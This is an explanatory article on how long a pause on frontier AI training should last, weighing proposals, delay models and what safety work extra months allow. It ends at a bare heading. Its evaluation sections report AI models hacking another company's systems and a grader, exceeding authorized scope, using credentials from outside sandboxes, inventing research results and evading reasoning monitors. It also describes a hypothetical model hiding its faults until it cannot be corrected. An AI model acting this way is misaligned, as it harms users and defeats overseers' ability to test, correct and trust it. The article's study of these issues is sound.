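# How long a moratorium on frontier AI training should last

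## Pauses on frontier AI training and the lengths proposed

A moratorium, or pause, on frontier AI training is a period in which developers, under a rule or agreement, train no models stronger than the strongest that already exist. Frontier models are the strongest current models and any that surpass them. A few companies build them, most of them American, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Supporters of a pause want time to test these systems, work on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend) and write laws before more powerful models arrive. Opponents say a pause would delay the benefits of AI and that rivals might keep training anyway.

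Public argument has mostly been about whether to pause at all, but the proposals differ at least as much over how long a pause should last, from 14 days to no end date. Hardly anyone has derived a length from data, and the proposals rest instead on judgments about how fast AI is improving, how quickly safety research is moving, and how far behind the nearest competitor is.

### What stops and what continues

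Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. A frontier training run is one that would produce a model stronger than the current best. Training begins with pretraining on huge datasets, followed by post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks, for instance by rewarding it for good answers. A company can stop one stage and continue the other, so a "training pause" may cover only one of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares count both stages as training in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

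Nobody can be sure how strong a model will be before it exists, so treaty drafters regulate compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. They measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance notice of runs above 10^22. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the same ceiling in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about AI. The ceiling is low enough to forbid even repeating past runs, since developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. Compute is also an imperfect stand-in for capability,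 because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some research too.

Existing models normally stay in use during a pause. The MIRI agreement would let people keep using current AI and let developers build narrow systems for work such as medical diagnosis. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, suggests a simple way to enforce a pause within one country: make companies spend all their compute on inference (running finished models) for outside customers. The companies would keep their revenue but have no chips left for training. The group concedes that this would not stop companies from stockpiling training data beforehand, and that their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Safety research normally continues too, but it needs compute, and inspectors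 will often struggle to tell it apart from work that makes models stronger.

Pacing means slowing the rise in capability without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". One way to pace is to impose a waiting period, a set time after a new model is ready during which its developer may not use it to build stronger ones. The waiting period is meant to guard against recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor.

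Two waiting periods of equal length can have very different effects. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) distinguishes the length of the wait from what it blocks and when it starts. In annawang's version, the wait starts when the developer files a fingerprint of the exact model with an auditor, and it blocks every use inside the company except safety testing. Training of that model continues. annawang argues that developers would submit fewer intermediate versions for testing if the wait also blocked training.

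### From two weeks to no end date

OpenAI and Anthropic have each briefly paused some of their training, acting alone. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after several of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, Fortune (2026) reported. It wanted the time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it tests models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

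The shortest standing commitment is Anthropic's, at **14 days**. Amodei announced it on November 30, 2026, as an experiment. For two weeks after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. The stated aim is to stop a new model from immediately working on its successor. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is nearly worthless. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when the only sensible thing is to stop.

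In the same essay, Amodei disclosed a delay of **at least six weeks** to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main reasons were to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Other research at Anthropic continues, so this is a delay to one stage of one company's work rather than a full pause.

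Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of **60 to 90 days**, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. It would apply to any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. Amodei argues that AI companies have used AI in their own work for years, mostly in unremarkable ways, and that a wait offers a principled line between those uses and a model that builds its successor without human understanding. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project quotes the passage and welcomes the idea but would make the period longer. In August, the AI Futures Project had floated a much stricter version, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least **nine months** earlier.

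The best-known proposal is a pause of at least **six months**. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for that long. The signers wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to agree on shared safety protocols. No leading laboratory stopped. Yudkowsky declined to sign, and argued in TIME that month that a limited pause fell far short of what the danger required. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause in 2023 made little sense because models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, which left researchers little to study. On this view, the value of a six-month pause depends on when it happens.

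The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could stop alone for about a year before China caught up. It starts from an American lead of four to eight months, then adds time because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and algorithms, and a halt would cut off that supply. Scher and colleagues estimate the same interval at around six months. Neither figure measures how much time safety work needs.

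Amodei hopes pacing will add **"an extra year or two"** before models reach critical levels of capability. In September he gave two reasons for pacing. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, largely because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He expects the added time to greatly reduce the risk if developers use it for alignment, and he wants companies and governments to coordinate to gain it without a halt.

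*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes a pause of about **five years**. The United States and China make a deal, let companies train stronger models under a shared, rising ceiling in the early 2030s, and then pause around 2035, when AIs are roughly as capable as the best human experts. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at every mental task, arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks it would otherwise have arrived in 2030, so the whole plan delays it by ten years, about half of which come from the pause.

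The capability level at which training stops matters as much as the length of the pause. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the plan, explains that expert-level AIs should be weak enough for guards to contain in secured data centres and strong enough to do alignment research there. Alexander also gives the planners' reasons for not waiting much longer. Arms-control deals tend to collapse, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The planners assume that a cheating government could hide about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and they calculate that such a hidden project would need somewhat more than a decade to become dangerous. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a small laboratory could eventually train a model that once required a data centre the size of a city.

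Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date because they expect any superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, regardless of the date. Scher and colleagues would hold the ban until developers can proceed safely, "potentially decades". In practice it could end much sooner, since the MIRI agreement would have the parties meet for a review every three years and let any of them withdraw on 12 months' notice.

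### The political position in December 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, which they said the world lacks, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself (Fortune, 2026). The signers turned to government partly because any laboratory that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage, a problem described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

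Amodei still opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the first reason seems to apply only to a pause that China does not join, and asks Amodei to say whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable. The answer matters because a verified agreement that included China would address the first reason, while the other two would count against even a worldwide pause.

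The AI Futures Project has moved towards favouring a pause. In August its members disagreed about whether aggressive pacing was already worthwhile, and some rated it neutral or only weakly good. On December 1 Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers agree not to push perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below a common level until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other forms of pacing.

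No federal law in the United States sets any of these lengths. Lotz notes that states have led on AI regulation so far and that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift after the November elections. Amodei's November essay sets out principles for a federal bill, including the waiting period and a government power to block the training of models that pose an unacceptable risk. He also endorses three bills already before Congress, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, but their aim is narrower. He uses them to support his argument that the United States has other ways to hold China back and can therefore take precautions at home.

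### Hazard and probability

Comparing these lengths requires a way to add up risk over time. The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The sum of the monthly hazards over a period is the cumulative hazard, H. Each month removes a small fraction of the remaining chance of getting through safely, and these repeated reductions multiply together, so the chance of no catastrophe by the end is close to e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is therefore

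P = 1 − e^(−H).

With a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, H is 0.12 and P is about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a given month only if none has happened earlier.

The AI Futures Project uses the same monthly figure, 1 percent, in an example of a risk ceiling, a rule that caps the hazard each developer may create. The example assumes, for illustration, that moving at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything takes 1.5 years and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation cuts that chance to around 40 percent. A 75 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard, H, of 1.39, or nearly 8 percent a month over the 18 months, and a 40 percent chance corresponds to an H of 0.51. Three companies that each run at the 1 percent ceiling would together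 add 0.03 a month to H and reach 0.51 in 17 months.

Because hazards add and probabilities do not, a month of safety work that removes a given amount of hazard is worth more when the total hazard, H, is low. Cutting H from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost 9 percentage points, from 18 to about 9.5 percent. Cutting it from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers the probability by less than 1.5 points, because so much danger remains from other sources. Whatever figures a government adopts, it should extend a pause for as long as another month would do more good than harm.

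## How much a pause delays dangerous systems

The benefit of another month of pause depends partly on how long it delays dangerous systems, which is rarely exactly a month. The nominal delay is the length written into the rule, and the effective delay is how much later a given capability arrives because of the rule. Anthropic has put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, but Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A waiting period can also delay some capabilities by more than its own length.

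### Where the lost weeks go

A halt to pretraining stops only one of several kinds of work that make AI more capable. Post-training continues unless the rule covers it, and developers can still get more out of finished models, for instance by giving them better tools or more computing time per question. Research on algorithms also continues, so a training run that starts six weeks late can use any better methods found in the meantime.

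Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated how much AI is accelerating work at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research. A pause that lets the newest models keep working on their successors would therefore probably leave most of that speed-up in place.

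Researchers disagree about how far algorithm research depends on compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. The compute needed for the most demanding innovations has doubled every year, yet Barnett doubts that caps on compute alone would slow innovation much. By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple theory in which experiments, and so compute, drive algorithmic progress. It derives that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. The theory assumes that AI cannot keep improving its own software without more chips. If the theory is right, a pause that takes chips away from research also slows algorithmic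 progress, but a pause that only cancels one big training run may speed it up by freeing chips for experiments.

Companies can also use the pause to write training code, test methods on small models and generate data, then start the large run on the day the pause ends. Even if a rule reserved all chips for serving customers, a company could still pay an outside firm to generate training data, or train later on logs of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on anything they keep from serving customers.

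Meanwhile, chips that companies ordered earlier keep arriving. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months (Heffernan, *The 2030 Compute Landscape*). On that trend, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 20 percent more compute than if it had started on time.

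### Estimates for pauses and waiting periods

Lifland's figures come from the AI Futures Model, a simulation that forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder (full automation of coding) and superintelligence (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). The usual version measures capability by multiplying all the compute a developer has used for training by the efficiency of its current software. The compute lost in a six-week pretraining pause is soon small compared with that of later, larger runs, and software keeps improving during the pause.

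That method probably slightly underestimates how much a pause delays dangerous systems. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* points out that the method applies each new algorithm to training that finished before the algorithm was discovered. A real developer must spend new compute to benefit from a new algorithm. Lifland thinks the two or three days are a slight underestimate, and this may be part of the reason.

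Waiting periods do much better. Lifland's group expects a 14-day wait applied throughout takeoff to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and top-expert-dominating AI by about four weeks. It expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so the delay would probably be shorter.

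A 60-day wait before researchers can use each new model can delay capabilities by more than 60 days. Researchers always have to work with an assistant that is 60 days old, which slows the next model, and that model then has to wait too. The handicap grows as progress speeds up, because models improve more in 60 days. By contrast, a single pause in pretraining happens once, and the developer can make up most of the loss.

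These are medians from very wide distributions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Model's published forecasts have median takeoff lengths of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving today and how much software progress depends on compute for experiments. The modellers estimated the second of these by polling AI researchers. Their December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had, largely because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point. METR's finding bears on the same estimate but points in the opposite direction. The forecasts are more useful for ranking kinds of pause than for predicting a date.

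### Smaller research budgets and older models

The AI Futures Project has also modelled two rules that slow progress without stopping it. One requires companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research, starting when they reach the Automated Coder. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. The group assumes the safety research will improve capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so the effective budget for capabilities research is about 10 percent of all compute.

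For a tenfold cut in research compute, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* puts the slowdown at about six times in the median case, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut covers experiments, automated researchers and training runs alike. At first progress slows by the full factor of ten, because the developer trains at a tenth of the speed. Software keeps improving, though, and each improvement makes the remaining training count for more, so progress recovers until capability grows about as fast as software does. The recovery is incomplete. A developer with fewer chips needs better software to reach the same capability, and each further improvement is harder to find. The slowdown N settles at

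N = r^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β)),

where r is the factor by which research effort falls and β measures how steeply new ideas become harder to find. If ideas hardly get harder, β is near zero and progress slows only by r. If they get harder very fast, it slows by the full ten. With r at 4 and β at 1, to take round numbers, N is about 6.3.

The sixfold figure compares two developers whose compute stays fixed after the cut. In Gan's model, growing compute weakens the rule considerably. The model's scenario rests on three unmeasured assumptions: takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed (a judgment borrowed from the AI Futures Project), compute doubles every six months, and a lab normally uses half of its compute for capability research. Cutting that share from 50 to 7.7 percent lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 30, and putting 10 percent into the same formula gives about 28. The delay is limited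 because, after 14 months of growth, a tenth of a lab's compute equals half of what it had at the start. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a related reason to expect modest effects. It argues that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so American companies that gave up a large share of theirs would lose less ground to rivals than one might think.

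The AI Futures Project's other rule is a nine-month lag on the models that companies use for AI research. Under Gan's equations, that lag would delay the end of takeoff by seven to eight months, and a full year's delay would require a 21-month lag. Lifland's group expects more delay per month of lag from the 60 to 90 day wait, which shows how much these estimates depend on the assumed value of having a newer model.

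A fixed research share adds most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak, whereas a lag allows faster early progress and slows the later stages. The lag has the largest effect if takeoff is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the newest one. The AI Futures Project considers time late in takeoff much more valuable than earlier time, because the danger is greater and better AIs are available to help with safety research.

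### The replay identity

Gan also works out what happens after a complete stop. Suppose a lab reaches the Automated Coder and does no capability research for a year. Its compute quadruples in that time. To repeat the research path it would have followed, it needs the same number of chips at each stage as before, and these are now a smaller part of its total. If compute doubles every d months, a lab that starts τ months late needs a research share of

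x₀ × 2^(−τ/d),

where x₀ is the share it would have used on time. Gan calls this the replay identity. With x₀ at one half, τ at 12 and d at 6, the share is one eighth. The lab then reaches every milestone exactly a year late, and the other three eighths of its compute are free for safety research or customers.

A year's pause delays dangerous systems by a full year only if the lab keeps limiting the share of its compute that goes to research afterwards. A lab that goes straight back to using half its compute for research has four times the research compute it would have had at the same stage without the pause. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the restarted lab would at first do research twice as fast.

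A 12-month pause delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months, because research speed from compute alone doubles every 12 months and the paused lab therefore starts at twice the speed. An unpaused lab finishes takeoff at month 18, after a total research effort proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83. The paused lab needs the same total effort but starts at month 12, when 2^(t/12) is 2 instead of 1, so it finishes when 2^(t/12) − 2 = 1.83, at month 23.2. Its takeoff lasts 11.2 months instead of 18. The first milestone after the restart is delayed by a full year, and later milestones are delayed by less.

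Slower growth in compute makes a pause more effective. The 5.2-month doubling time is for the largest training runs, which have grown partly because developers run them for longer. Heffernan reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubles about every nine months. That is closer to what a lab would gain by waiting. Growth may slow further. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to build and that investors will want to see returns before they pay for the next step. The figures below keep Gan's 18-month takeoff and change only the growth rate of compute.

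| Compute doubles every | Research share needed to repeat the path a year late | Delay to the end of takeoff if the lab returns to a half share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.5% | 5.2 months |
| 9 months | 20% | 6.7 months |
| 12 months | 25% | 7.6 months |
| 24 months | 35% | 9.4 months |
| No growth | 50% | 12 months |

At the nine-month rate, the lab needs a fifth of its compute to repeat the path, and an unrestrained restart wastes a little under half of the pause. The answer also depends on how strongly extra compute speeds up research. Halving that effect would change the final date as much as halving compute growth, raising the 5.2 months to 7.6.

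In Gan's model, compute grows at the same rate whatever the rule, but companies that cannot train new models might buy fewer chips, which would lengthen the effective delay. The model also leaves out the algorithm research and data preparation that would continue during a real pause and shorten the delay.

### Compute overhang

Critics of the six-month pause proposed in 2023 argued that it would delay dangerous AI only slightly and make progress faster for a while after it ended, when models would be stronger and each month would matter more. The dangerous period could then start later but pass more quickly.

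Compute overhang is computing power that accumulates during a pause and speeds progress once it ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a cap on training compute causes rapid progress later only if the policy ends suddenly or companies evade it, and if progress can return largely to where it would have been. An immediate return to a half share meets the first condition and part of the second. In Gan's scenario, AI passes through the upper half of the capability range in about 2.1 months after a year's pause, compared with 2.9 months without one. On these numbers, the critics are right that a pause can shorten the most dangerous stretch, but this one still delays the end of takeoff by more than five months.

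This risk is greater for an early pause than a late one, because a pause at a high level of capability directly adds time at that level. But it is hard to know when AI has reached that level. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that this uncertainty makes an absolute pause unwise, and prefers caps that rise at an adjustable rate or taxes that governments can raise and lower. Such rules also avoid a sudden restart. In Gan's scenario, a cap that held research to one eighth of compute after a year's pause would prevent the catch-up altogether.

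Governments could instead stop the chips from accumulating. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that frontier AI depends on "a very specific supply chain", which governments could use to limit supply. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one contributor to the scenario preferred a version that heavily restricts the supply of compute and lets algorithms advance slowly, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The published plan allows far more data centres and tries to slow algorithmic progress, so it needs a way to deal with the chips if the deal collapses. The planners propose "mutually assured compute destruction". They compare unused compute to dry tinder, and think the danger is greater under an international agreement, which might last for years, than under a domestic pause of about a year.

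Limits on chips would not help if someone found an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another participant in the same discussion thought this was likely and wanted to restrict the publication of AI research as well. Someone estimated in reply that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute, in which case limits on chips would slow most algorithm research too. A member of the AI Futures Project saw some benefit in restricting publication but objected that the public would then find it harder to judge the risks of AI and developers' safety claims.

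## What evaluation and alignment work can do with extra months

A delay lowers risk mainly through the work people do during it. Safety productivity is how much a month of that work lowers the hazard from later models, and the published figures for it are judgments. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is patchy, but it shows how long outside testers had with new models, what they found, and how quickly developers reduced bad behaviour once they could measure it.

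### What the time is for

Amodei asks people who propose a slowdown what they would do with the time. His own answer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, is operational excellence, alignment, interpretability and testing. These areas need different things, so a pause helps some more than others.

Operational excellence means running an AI company without careless mistakes, for instance by keeping test systems properly cut off from the internet. Anthropic spent its pause of several weeks largely on this. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI used its own pause to tighten security and run more safety tests. This work takes engineers and time but little compute, and it does not require a stronger model. A pause helps partly because some of those engineers would otherwise be building the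 next model. Much of the work can also be finished, so once a company has isolated its test systems and checked that the isolation holds, another month adds little.

Dangerous-capability tests show what a model could do if it were misused or out of control, such as breaking into a company's network. Testers need the finished model, expert staff and tasks hard enough to expose the model's limits, and they are running out of such tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In April, Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had found in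 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

To find out how long a task takes a person, testers have to pay people to do it, and a 66-hour task takes more than a working week. By the time a harder set of tasks is ready, developers may have released stronger models. A pause keeps models from advancing while testers prepare the tasks. It also gives evaluators time to hire, which matters because few outside groups have the trust of both the companies and the public. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to "METR's monopoly on trust".

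Alignment training changes the model, for example by rewarding it for stopping at a restriction instead of working around it. It uses a lot of compute, since developers must train the model, test the result and often train again. Developers can do this during a pause only if the rule lets them retrain existing models, which a ban on all post-training would not.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. In 2025 Amodei compared its goal to a highly accurate MRI scan for AI, and warned that AI as a whole was further ahead than interpretability and advancing quickly. Progress depends heavily on researchers' ideas, and researchers have plenty to examine in today's models. But they can't check whether a method works on a stronger model until that model exists.

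Amodei sees more use for extra time now than in 2023 because alignment research needed stronger models. He compares such research on 2023 models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This reasoning does not apply to security and monitoring, which engineers could have improved in 2023 too.

Extra time is also useful outside the laboratory. On the Lawfare podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project ranked loss of control over AI first among the problems that delay should help with, followed by concentration of power, world war, jobs, and terrorists with biological weapons. Alignment research does little for most of these. Courts, legislatures and voters have to deal with them. In an interview in Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo expected society to change more slowly than AI because people would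 still think at normal speed, even with AI assistants.

### What testers found, and how long they had

In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI was giving safety testers days to evaluate its models, sometimes less than a week. Testers had six months with GPT-4. Later that year, METR had four weeks with GPT-5 before its release. It tested whether the model was capable enough to be dangerous, but did not assess its alignment.

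Showing that a flaw has been fixed takes longer than finding it, because testers have to wait for the repair and then search again. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards whatever the request, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI says that it fixed the problem and that outside testers it hired confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final version. A very short testing period is likely to end after testers find a flaw but before they can confirm that it has been fixed.

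Extra time does not help if the test itself fails. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with good access, including the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published. The model broke rules and exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had evaluated. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. It probably needed cheat-proof tasks more than it needed extra days with the existing ones.

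OpenAI learned more from a different method, deployment simulation, in which researchers take real conversations with an older model and have the new one respond instead. In about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services or inventing research results. GPT-5.5 did so far less often. If each task independently carries that risk, a test of 100 tasks would miss the problem completely 78 percent of the time. Detecting rare failures takes thousands of runs, so compute and realistic data matter more here than extra months.

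Some faults took months to understand. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. METR published its investigation in late August, and in September speakers on ChinaTalk discussed new reports that the break-in was much worse than people had thought. Amodei wrote that month that agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the grader, the system that scored their work. A 14-day wait from the break-in would have ended before METR published anything, and a 60-day wait would have ended at about the time the worse reports came out.

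Developers have been much faster at reducing faults that they know how to measure. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorized target in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic ran a comparable test in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. In November, Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. Neither company stopped its research for long to achieve this.

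These results may make the newer models look better than they are. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra recognized tests about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers had difficulty knowing what the model's good behaviour meant and told OpenAI that they could not tell whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluation group.

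OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests and in some of them was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that equal scores mean developers are losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading and the problems harder over time. Poor results still change decisions. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

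Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside the companies permanently, with roughly an employee's access. They could then examine training as it happens instead of testing the finished model in the last weeks before release. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but thinks the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Good access could add months of useful testing without delaying any model.

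### How much time the work needs

Amodei hopes for a year or two because he thinks developers largely determine the size of the risk and can make it very small with the right choices. The fall in measured misconduct during 2026 is some evidence for this view. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he complains that Amodei doesn't argue for his claim that careful developers can build far more powerful AI safely, or give any reason to think that Anthropic would notice if it were wrong.

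Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. He does not believe that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research, and he calls the companies' plans for that "nebulous". He and Amodei differ partly because they apply different standards. A year or two of work could greatly reduce the chance of a disaster with the next few models and still leave everyone unsure how to align superintelligence. They also disagree about whether a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small.

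In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said he expects the work to take a long time, mainly because failures can stay hidden. A capable model with the wrong goals might realize that its developers would correct it, and behave well until they no longer could. Researchers usually improve a system by watching it fail and fixing the cause, which they can't do if the model hides its faults. The failures people caught in 2026 were mostly visible, but that doesn't show how many others they missed.

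He also expects delays to add up. AI may go through several changes of basic design before superintelligence, with many training runs for each, and developers may have to stop and restart some of them. Safety may also take extra resources, which Kokotajlo calls a safety tax and compares to the price of seat belts and airbags in a car. If an aligned model needs more compute than an unaligned one, its developers will have to train it for longer. He thinks all this will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research.

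Yudkowsky and Soares want an even longer delay. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, but suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help with the transition. If alignment is too hard for the people now working on it, extra months will achieve little. But children born under such a programme would need about twenty years to grow up and learn the field, so the pause would have to last at least that long, and a treaty would have to survive several changes of government.

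Kokotajlo hopes that AI can supply the extra ability much sooner. He imagines using the first years of a slowdown to build AIs that match human researchers and are actually aligned. A billion of them, thinking a hundred times faster than people, might solve the remaining problems in a few years. Still, he does not expect the world to solve these problems in time, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt his group's plan.

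The objection to this plan is that it relies on aligned AI to produce aligned AI. In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz calls it close to the worst possible plan. He thinks alignment is one of the hardest tasks for even a well-meaning AI to get right, and that small mistakes grow as each generation of AI aligns the next. Kokotajlo's answer is to go slowly and publish the research, so that outsiders can catch errors before anyone builds on them. How long a pause should last therefore depends a good deal on whether people will be able to trust AIs to do this research, which is itself an unsolved alignment problem.

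### Why each month may buy less

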